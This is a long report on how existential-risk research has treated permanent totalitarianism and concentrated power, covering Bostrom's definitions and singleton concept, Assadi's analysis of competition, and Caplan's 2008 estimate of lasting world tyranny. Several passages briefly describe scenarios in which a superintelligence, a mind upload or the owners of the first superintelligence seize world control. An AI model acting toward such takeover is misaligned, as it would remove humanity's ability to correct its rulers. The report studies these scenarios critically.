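# Totalitarianism and concentrated power in existential-risk research

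## What the field counts as an existential risk, and what its critics say it leaves out

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. It took shape in the early 2000s around the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its usual subjects are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Its central definition also covers a world in which people survive but live permanently under rulers they cannot remove. How seriously the field has treated that outcome, and concentrated power in general, is disputed. Critics, including some at the field's own institutes, say that it neglects power, politics and the state.

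### Catastrophes that people survive

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". It classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole globe up to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing, so an event can qualify without killing anyone. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already made this point about individuals, counting a lifetime in prison as a "terminal" outcome along with death and permanent brain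 damage.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute use an imaginary tyranny to show why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, prevents every rebellion by mass surveillance and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and no humans survive. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But humanity had lost most of what it had to lose long before then, so they want a definition that dates the catastrophe to the regime's arrival, as Bostrom's does.

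Defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential works less well for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's next example, in which the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Excluding this case would leave out exactly the kind of event that people should try to prevent, but if we include it and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss will have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

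To illustrate the revised definition, suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is one in ten. The regime's victory cuts expected value from 100 to 10, which is an existential catastrophe. If the regime later closes off the last way out, expected value falls from 10 to 0, which is another. A successful escape would instead raise it from 10 back to 100. The paper calls such a gain a "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. Because the definition treats loss as a matter of degree, a tyranny need not last forever to count as an existential catastrophe.

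The definition of existential risk is still unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the candidate definitions because it was "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". A wide definition also covers much more than tyranny. Bostrom's includes any future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this puts a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technical progress in the same class as extinction by nuclear war.

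Cremer and Kemp would rather split the subject, so that researchers study extinction and catastrophe as empirical risks and treat the question of which forms of society are worth avoiding as a matter for ethics. This is slightly awkward for anyone who wants more attention to tyranny, because a permanent dictatorship that killed few people would then be mostly an ethical question. They do suggest that the ethical work could begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

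In ordinary use, "existential risk" tends to mean only extinction, leaving out the catastrophes humanity would survive. Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, a figure that covers permanent dystopia and unrecovered collapse as well as extinction. As Cremer and Kemp complain, the media repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction. The abstract of Davidson's *Extinctiopolitics* (2022), an academic critique of the field, contains the same error. American law deliberately leaves out survivable outcomes. A 2022 act, now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, defines "existential risk" as only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A world dictatorship that kept its subjects alive would fall outside this definition. The field's own usage is closer to Bostrom's. The *Existential risk* wiki entry on the Alignment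 Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, lists permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic whose subjects include totalitarianism, uses the term for anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale. The Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives rough magnitudes. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion in damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world was unaffected. The editors saw no need to set an exact cut-off between the two.

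Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave later generations free to rebuild. A pandemic from which humanity could recover, for example, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can draw this line with confidence, because nobody knows whether a single global disaster could change the long-run course of history.

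### When a tyranny counts as existential

Most undemocratic governments are far from either category. An authoritarian government keeps political power in a few hands and punishes people who contest it, but it may leave work, worship and family life largely alone if they pose no threat. A totalitarian government seeks to control those as well. A long article by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy in which the whole population is completely subservient to the state. This subservience is enforced and maintained by mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. The article cites figures from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, showing that about half the world's countries are autocracies and a fifth are closed autocracies, whose citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators.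 Totalitarian states are a small subset of these, and North Korea is the usual current example.

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, murdered about a quarter of the country's people. On Bostrom's grid this is crushing in severity but still far from the existential corner, because it happened in one country and ended when Vietnam's army drove the movement out. The survivors had a future that the Khmer Rouge did not control.

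Many readers will find that way of sorting atrocities cold, and some scholars think it is mistaken. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that people who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, and that this fits Bostrom's own language about permanent limits on humanity's potential. This seems right as a description of what the perpetrators want. But a completed genocide is still local in scope on the grid, because the definition concerns humanity as a whole and the rest of humanity survives, however final the loss is for the people who suffer it.

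Whether a tyranny is existential therefore depends on how far it reaches and how long it lasts. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase "stable totalitarianism" for a regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia. No such regime has existed so far. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Longer rule means more victims, but it also changes the kind of harm. People who lived under past tyrannies could hope that a war, a revolt or the ruler's death would eventually free them or their grandchildren. Without that prospect, the tenth that remained in the numerical example above shrinks towards zero.

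Anyone who calls concentrated power an existential risk must show both that the rulers would do great harm and that nothing would dislodge them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that an argument for either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It is much harder to show that correction would fail, because some means of correction has eventually worked against nearly every regime on record.

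### The institutes and their funders

The field is small, and its members mostly know one another's work. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Cambridge has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, funds research and campaigns, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, takes the scholars' advice to government. These organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, which includes 80,000 Hours. According to Cremer and Kemp, most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, philanthropists have given its institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, and the wealthy donors often hold advisory positions too. Davidson names Elon Musk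 and Jaan Tallinn among these donors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the largest single figure, citing a 2024 article for the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on existential risk from AI.

### Three forms of the charge

The complaint that this field neglects power combines several complaints, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another. This report divides them into an absence claim, a framing claim and a complicity claim, though the critics themselves do not separate them.

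One paper shows why it helps to sort the criticisms. In 2019 Bostrom published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", an essay on what it might take to protect civilisation from very destructive technologies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see its logic leading to pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. Surveillance at that scale is a form of power, so the essay counts against the claim that the field never discusses power. It may also be the best evidence for the criticism that the field's remedies are dangerous.

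The absence claim is that the field does not discuss power. Few critics say this outright. Hobson and Corry come closest when they note the field's "relative non-engagement with sociology, social theory and critical analyses of security", but even that remark is about which disciplines the researchers read. The claim can be tested against the field's texts. It would hold if the field's definitions, lists of risks and best-known books left out tyranny. A sustained treatment by a recognised member of the field would count against it, but only if it appeared before the critics wrote, since work from 2025 cannot show that a critic of 2021 was wrong at the time. The amount of discussion also matters, because one chapter in twenty years would disprove "never" but would still be compatible with neglect.

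According to the framing claim, the field treats power mostly as something that technology may one day produce, and seldom as something that produces dangerous technology now. This criticism arose inside the field. When Cremer and Kemp (2021) posted an early version of their paper, she was at the Future of Humanity Institute and he was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the 2024 version, they describe a habit of treating hazards as if they "naturally and apolitically arise" from technological progress that nobody steers, with little study of the political and economic forces behind them. In *Who shapes global risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, FJehn (2026) assumes instead that humans shape existential risk and that very few of them have the power to do so. He observes that his neighbours have no say in whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war.

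Testing the framing claim means checking where each text places power in the chain of causes. In one kind of story, better surveillance arrives and a dictator uses it to rule forever. In another, a few governments or company owners race to build a weapon, and the race is why the weapon exists. The claim would be supported if nearly all of the literature told the first kind of story. Work that identifies who creates a hazard, what they gain from it and what could restrain them would count against it. Some texts will do both, and for those it matters which part of the argument leads to the recommendations.

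The most far-reaching criticism is that the field itself would help to concentrate power, through its remedies, its values or its funders. Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe cause harm themselves, and fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Hobson and Corry foresee a "global security elite" acting in humanity's name. Davidson asks what ideological function the field's visions of catastrophe serve, and points to its billionaire donors.

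Two kinds of evidence bear on this claim. The first is the remedies that members of the field have proposed, including whether each would move authority into fewer hands, what checks come with it, and whether any government has used the field's reasoning to justify taking new powers. Proposals that spread authority more widely would count against the claim, as would cases in which researchers saw the danger of their own remedy and changed or dropped it. The second is funding, meaning who pays, what they own and whether the research they fund ever threatens their interests. Funding is harder to interpret. A large gift from the owner of an AI company shows that he had an opportunity to influence the work. Showing that he did so would require further evidence, such as a dropped question, a softened finding or a pattern of grants that avoids the donor's own business.

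## Permanent tyranny in the first definitions, 2002 to 2006

The idea that technology could make a world empire both possible and lasting is older than existential-risk research. In the 1967 edition of *Politics Among Nations*, first published in 1948, the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote, "Today no technological obstacle stands in the way of a world-wide empire." He argued that the great ancient empires lacked the technical means to conquer all of the world they knew or to keep it permanently, but that modern weapons, transport and communications let a conqueror take the whole world and hold it.

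Bostrom does not cite Morgenthau. He instead came to the idea of permanent tyranny while listing the ways humanity might fail to become what technology could make it, and this shaped his view of why such a tyranny would be bad.

### A Reich that ends and a regime that does not

The grid in *Existential Risks* is simpler than the 2013 version. It has three scopes (personal, local and global) and two intensities (endurable and terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it. A terminal disaster kills them or permanently cripples their chance of living the lives they want. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

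Bostrom uses a tyranny to show the limit of that category. He writes that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, but he classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. It could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. He also classes a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided that it passes.

He sorts existential risks into four classes, borrowing two of the names from T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on but never reach "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater minds, bodies and lifespans than ours. In a "shriek", they reach it, but achieve only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly evolves away from nearly everything we value.

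World tyranny appears in two of these classes. The crunches include a "misguided world government". Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and stops technical progress. Advanced surveillance or mind control might protect it from insurrection forever. The shrieks include a "repressive totalitarian global regime", an intolerant world government that rules a posthuman society and allows only a small part of the good that society could contain.

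The two entries differ in how advanced technology is when the rulers halt further change. The distinction does not depend on how the rulers treat people, and neither entry mentions killings, prisons or secret police. In both, the harm is the loss of a better future. This follows from a definition based on lost potential, but it leaves out most of what people ordinarily fear about totalitarianism.

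In the entry on the repressive regime, Bostrom also devotes three sentences to an idea that became the subject of its own literature in 2025. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could choose the AI's goals and use it to take over. The world might then reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

### How much room tyranny got

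*Existential Risks* is long enough for a rough word count to show where Bostrom's attention went. The figures below leave out headings and notes.

| Passage | Class | Words (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Bang | 600 |
| Badly programmed or flawed superintelligence | Bang and shriek | 110 |
| Takeover by an enhanced "upload", a human mind copied into a computer | Shriek | 240 |
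| Misguided world government or another static society | Crunch | 130 |
| Repressive totalitarian global regime | Shriek | 110 |
| Readiness for pre-emptive action | Policy advice | 650 |

The two entries on tyranny together get less than half the space given to nanotechnology, meaning microscopic self-copying machines that could consume the biosphere. Rogue AI, which later became the field's largest concern, gets even less space than tyranny. The entry on the upload arguably counts as tyranny too, since the upload starts as one person's mind and ends up imposing that person's preferences on everyone. With that entry included, seizures of world power take up about 480 words.

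The absence claim is therefore false of the field's founding list, at least if taken literally, but Bostrom's treatment is thin. His only reference for the misguided world government is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and he cites nothing for the repressive regime. None of the 104 works in his bibliography appears from its title to be a study of a dictatorship. Hobson and Corry's later complaint about the field's reading fits this paper well.

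Bostrom also gave his two tyrannies different priorities. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability" and wanted strategists to take them seriously. Within each class he ranked the entries roughly by likelihood. The misguided world government came second among the crunches, after resource depletion or ecological destruction. The repressive regime came third among the shrieks, after the upload and the flawed superintelligence.

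The evidence on the framing claim is mixed. Bostrom treats power as a cause of danger in the nanotechnology entries, where rival states build up weapons because each has an incentive to escalate and to strike first, and where military use makes accidents harder to avoid. But he also holds that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and he does not ask who profits from it or whether anyone could restrain them.

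### The advice of 2002

The longest passage in the table is advice to governments. Bostrom supposes that a leading laboratory has built an "assembler", a machine that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. He also supposes that dangerous replicators are much easier to build than defences against them. He wants a coalition of states to limit what anyone may do with assemblers and to monitor compliance until defences exist. States that refuse to join would first face pressure, then force.

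He says explicitly that this could mean a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign country that had attacked nobody. In his view, going ahead with the technology without enough regulation would count as aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He adds that the intervention should go no further than its aim requires, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they struck. But he names no court or council to check the attackers' judgement that the danger is real, so in practice the strongest states would decide. This is evidence for the complicity claim, though the case is hypothetical and deliberately extreme.

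His advice on surveillance is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Among the crunches, Bostrom names advanced surveillance as a way for a bad world government to make itself permanent. In his policy section, he lists surveillance among the technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it would help enforce regulations against dangerous inventions. He concedes in an endnote that dictatorships could use it too, adding that people can use hammers to crush skulls. He recommends the writer David Brin's two-way transparency, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. He gives this serious safeguard only one sentence and does not explain how citizens would make a reluctant government accept it.

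Other recommendations by Bostrom would spread authority or at least share it. He calls for an international framework to divide the costs of reducing risk fairly, supports traditions that help democracies prosper, and wants security policy to move gradually from unilateral strength towards an integrated international system.

The paper ends with a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. A permanent world dictatorship would not count as okay, but the ten-year Reich would, because it is endurable. Taken literally, the rule would favour a policy that caused a decade of tyranny if it also made extinction slightly less likely. Bostrom accepts that there are other moral objectives, so he is not committed to that trade. Still, the rule gives a temporary tyranny no weight of its own, and rulers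 who take emergency powers usually promise that the powers are temporary.

### From competition to the singleton

Bostrom gave a further reason to take world government seriously in an appendix on how a civilisation might end in a whimper. His argument starts with digital minds, which could copy and modify themselves almost instantly and so would evolve far faster than humans. Some, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on play, art or other things that we value but that do not contribute to growth. Others would put everything into growth.

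Suppose the two groups start at equal size, and the growers increase by 100 per cent a year and the hobbyists by 90 per cent. After 50 years the growers outnumber the hobbyists by 13 to one, and after a century the hobbyists are under 1 per cent of the total. If everyone respects property rights, the hobbyists can keep growing in absolute numbers while their share shrinks, but they may die out if the growers can take what they own.

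A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing the growers, but it would then fall behind a society that did not. Bostrom therefore thinks the only solution may be a world with a single independent agent at the top. He calls this a singleton.

Bostrom (2006) defined the word more fully in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note written the year before. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. An Earth-wide government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

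The definition does not specify who rules or how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine or the upload from the 2002 paper. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government, if everyone came to hold the same basic values or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and could detect cheats. A singleton could contain as many independent people and purposes as a liberal democracy does.

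All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In an arms race, for example, two rivals may both prefer to disarm, but neither dares to go first, and a treaty helps only if someone can enforce it. Bostrom adds a race to colonise space that would burn up its resources, and the evolutionary decline of the hobbyists. He also includes the danger that one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or rob everyone else. Whoever gained that lead might well form a singleton. Bostrom hopes that a singleton created beforehand would share the benefits more fairly, so one concentration of power would serve as the defence against another.

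He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, extrapolating from the growth of human societies from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI could help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder one that relied on strong central control. Once formed, a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

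### Why the same stability makes a bad singleton permanent

Bostrom saw the danger himself, writing that under a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket." When a state goes bad, he observes, other states may overtake it, invade it or set an example that inspires its people to revolt. Some of its people may emigrate, and foreign inventions may reach it. The Vietnamese invasion that drove the Khmer Rouge from power was one such check. A singleton would remove all these checks at once, because there would be no other state.

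A singleton can end an arms race for good only if it can stop anyone, anywhere, who tries to restart it. It must therefore be able to detect secret projects and defeat whoever is behind them. A government with these abilities can use them equally well against reformers.

Making the singleton more durable does not help, because it prolongs bad rule as much as good. If the singleton has a 1 per cent chance of falling in any century, it will last 10,000 years on average. Cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent extends the average to 100,000 years. Supporters would need a form of stability that works only for good government.

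A democratic world republic comes closest, since voters could replace its officials without threatening the republic's supremacy. But officials who cancelled elections would control the world's only security forces. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it as a precaution. This is sensible advice for rulers who mean well, but others would have no reason to follow it, and his note contains no constitutional design that would bind them.

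### Whether competition leaves any other way out

If only a singleton can stop destructive competition, people may have to accept the gamble. In a later paper, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI examines that premise. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical model is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered the foragers and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. No one could decide whether humanity should make the change.

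Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage and do harm in the long run. Strong coordination among many parties could achieve the same without a common ruler. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a lower limit:

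P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of these a 50 per cent chance gets a floor of 12.5 per cent. The floor falls below 1 per cent only for someone who is nearly certain of one way out or fairly confident of all three. At 80 per cent each, for example, it is 0.8 per cent. The calculation assumes that humanity does not first die out or lose control to AI systems, so Assadi scales the result down for those possibilities. A low floor also does not guarantee a good choice, since a world government could still fail to use its power wisely.

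The middle route has some precedent. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, policing the system themselves. Sovereign states achieved something similar in the campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Restraining every military and economic rival indefinitely would be much harder, and an arrangement strong enough to do it might meet Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton anyway.

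A strong defensive advantage is the cleaner alternative because it needs no central power. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. But impregnable borders would also protect any tyrant who ruled behind them, because outsiders could not invade to free the population, though the tyranny would at least be local.

World government could also come about without anyone's consent. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi notes that a comparable surge could lift a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. If only one power had a reliable shield against nuclear missiles, that might give it similar dominance without any economic growth. These are modern versions of the technical means for Morgenthau's world-wide empire, and whoever got them first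 would control the world's future.

Assadi does not recommend pushing for world government, because moving towards one raises the risk of global tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued in 2008 that a totalitarian state with no outside world to compete with could stagnate safely. Assadi suggests that coordination among many states may be more promising, but leaves open whether it could ever be strong enough.

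## Caplan's 2008 argument that a totalitarian state could last a thousand years

Bryan Caplan, the economist whom Assadi cites, teaches at George Mason University and mostly studies irrational voters. Bostrom and Cirkovic asked him to write a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which became *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). In it, he asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. He reasons that totalitarianism probably does not belong in a book on global catastrophes if those regimes were bound to fail quickly, but that it is one of the most important risks to stop early if they fell through mistakes a later ruler could avoid. He thinks the second explanation is closer to the truth.

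### Why the regimes of the twentieth century softened or fell

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and Caplan argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power. The rest served to remake human nature, turning people with private concerns into willing servants of the state. Since people do not want to change that much, the rulers had to threaten harsh punishment and carry it out on a massive scale to make the threats credible.

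Caplan's evidence comes mainly from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. The Nazis fell only because foreign armies defeated them. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and in both countries the change came from their successors.

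Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also let the novelist Alexandr Solzhenitsyn, a critic of Stalin, publish some of his work, which demoralised loyal communists at home and abroad. Other leading communists removed Khrushchev and silenced the discussion, but they grew old, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and within six years the Soviet Union no longer existed. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power soon after Mao's death in 1976. He played down Maoist ideology and moved towards a market economy, and China remained a dictatorship but was no longer totalitarian.

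Caplan argues that communism collapsed because its new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, although they could have carried on. He rejects the conclusion of many people in the West that it collapsed because it did not work, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

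Ordinary people play little part in this account. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators. Mises had argued that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. If Caplan is right, the people most dangerous to a totalitarian regime are hidden sceptics near the top of the party, and the most dangerous moment is the choice of a new leader.

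Caplan thinks comparison with other countries was probably the most important reason that career party officials lost faith in the party. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and raise a few generations of leaders who had not been exposed to foreign ideas. But it could then no longer borrow inventions from abroad, and its neighbours would eventually grow strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian state that lives among free ones therefore cannot shield its future leaders from foreign ideas without becoming weaker.

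### A world without free neighbours

A totalitarian world state would not face this choice. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stop developing without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". Bostrom had already noted that a singleton would have no foreign rivals to invade it or inspire a revolt. Caplan adds that free neighbours also affect what the ruling party believes.

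Caplan argues that a world of several totalitarian states could be almost as stable as a single totalitarian world government. His example is George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three such states cover the Earth and fight one another for ever. All three are poor and miserable, so contact with foreigners would not disillusion their citizens. Each state would have to keep pace only with other stagnant societies, and if one fell so far behind that another conquered it, the world would move closer to a single government. The risk for the rulers would be secession, because each new independent country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

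Caplan expected a world government to grow slowly and by consent. The European Union had taken Western and Central Europe perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and he thought that other regions might copy it and that the resulting blocs might merge. He also thought that governments tired of negotiating environmental treaties one problem at a time might set up a global environmental agency, which would end up running much of its members' economic policy if it were strong enough to succeed. Some scholars of international relations went further. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, the theorist Alexander Wendt, whom Caplan does not cite, had called a world government "inevitable".

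Caplan answered two of Bostrom's points in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the existing system of states does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, but that there was at least a modest chance it would later turn totalitarian, and no free country would then be left outside it. Caplan also read Bostrom's 2006 note on the singleton as allowing for one country to subdue the rest after a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI. He thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the discovery before that country could exploit its lead.

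The chapter just before Caplan's in *Global Catastrophic Risks* takes the opposite view. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder discuss factories that could build weapons and more factories atom by atom. They argue that a lead of even a few months might be decisive. Knowing this, each government would have reason to strike before its rivals caught up, and the struggle could "quite possibly produce a global dictator". They conclude that either a war with such weapons or domination by governments that possess them is highly likely before 2100. Their scenario starts from competition between states, so it is an early exception to the framing claim. It is also closer to what the field later feared from AI than Caplan's gradual federation is.

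### How technology could keep the successors loyal

Caplan agrees that better surveillance, such as Orwell's "telescreen", a television that watches its viewers, would make dissidents easier to find, but he doubts that it would make a regime last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin already kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Cameras also cannot identify an official who appears loyal but privately doubts the system and will dismantle it once he is in charge.

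He worries more about technologies that could identify such people or prevent them from emerging. Brain scans might expose sceptics before they rose in the party, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without noticeably reducing their productivity. Genes influence political outlook to some extent, so a regime could bar people genetically predisposed to critical thinking from the party. A more ambitious regime could kill or sterilise them, or take over reproduction and raise selected children in state institutions. He thinks a secret reformer would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top.

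Longer lives would solve the succession problem more simply, since a ruler who does not age needs no successor. Caplan thinks it is reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still have been in power in 2008 if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

He also considers the objection that Orwell was wrong about technology, because fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. He replies that later inventions could have a different effect from earlier ones. Some of the new techniques might even make a totalitarian state less violent, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*, because the state would not need to terrorise people who wanted to obey.

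### The 5 per cent estimate

Caplan ends the chapter by estimating the probability that "a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1000 years" and then "last for a 1000 years or more". His "unconditional probability", the one he assigns given everything he knew at the time, is 5%. He also gives four estimates that depend on future events.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
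| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Control over genetic screening changes Caplan's estimate of the risk by a factor of a little over three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250, so he plainly thinks that political unification matters most. But part of that gap comes from how he framed the question. A world government of any kind can hardly exist while the number of independent countries stays the same, so the 0.1 per cent is low almost by definition. The more informative figure is the 25 per cent chance he gives of a totalitarian government lasting a millennium if the world unites.

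The estimates also fit badly with the rest of the chapter. If a totalitarian world government requires the number of countries to fall to one, then:

P(lasting world totalitarianism) = P(one country) × P(lasting world totalitarianism, given one country)

Caplan's overall estimate is 5 per cent, and his estimate if the world becomes one country is 25 per cent, which together imply a 20 per cent chance of unification within 1,000 years. This is inconsistent with his statement a page earlier that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. Even a 50 per cent chance of unification would raise his overall estimate to 12.5 per cent. He may have been imagining a loose union whose members would still count as countries, but he does not say so. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork but defends them as a way to clarify debate and make people consistent.

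The legal scholar Ilya Somin accepts Caplan's mechanism. But he guesses, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that even if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50 per cent.

### When the protection is the greater danger

*Global Catastrophic Risks* calls for stronger efforts against most of the dangers it covers, but Caplan warns that some of those efforts might lead to something worse. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces an intolerable evil that only great sacrifice can remove. A movement to save humanity from extinction could make that claim more plausibly than most. Extreme pessimism about the environment, for instance, could justify a "Green totalitarianism". In a scenario Caplan calls particularly scary, exaggerated fears of doomsday persuade countries to unite, and the union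 becomes totalitarian.

This is the core of the complicity claim, and it appeared in the field's own anthology 13 years before Cremer and Kemp posted the first version of their paper. Caplan allows an exception if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, in which case he considers a small probability of totalitarianism the lesser evil. But he thinks people underrate moderation and inaction. He points out that many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich anyway, while countries that waged total war on it often starved.

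He also doubts that a totalitarian government would be good at spotting catastrophes, since its officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such a government can be effective once it takes a threat seriously, as Stalin's rapid development of the atomic bomb showed. In *Book review*, a September 2008 blog post, Bayesian Investor picked out this claim from the chapter as interesting. A commenter thought the claim useless and possibly dangerous, because Stalin's regime was itself a greater disaster than almost any natural one. The reviewer replied that would-be totalitarians have a motive to exaggerate threats, which makes it all the more important to assess each threat accurately.

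The warning applies to some precautions much more than others. When Caplan repeated it on Econlib, an economics site, in August 2008, a reader objected that asteroid watchers were asking only for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and cameras. Buying that equipment doesn't require a world government, but monitoring every laboratory on Earth might.

Caplan opposes banning the dangerous technologies, partly because he thinks a ban would fail where there is demand for them and partly because he thinks they would do great good. He considers it madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of the secret police in 1,000 years. He wants individuals to be free to use the new techniques while the public watches governments closely. Parents who chose their children's genes would want many different things, so the next generation would be healthier but still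 varied, whereas a government with the same power could breed for obedience.

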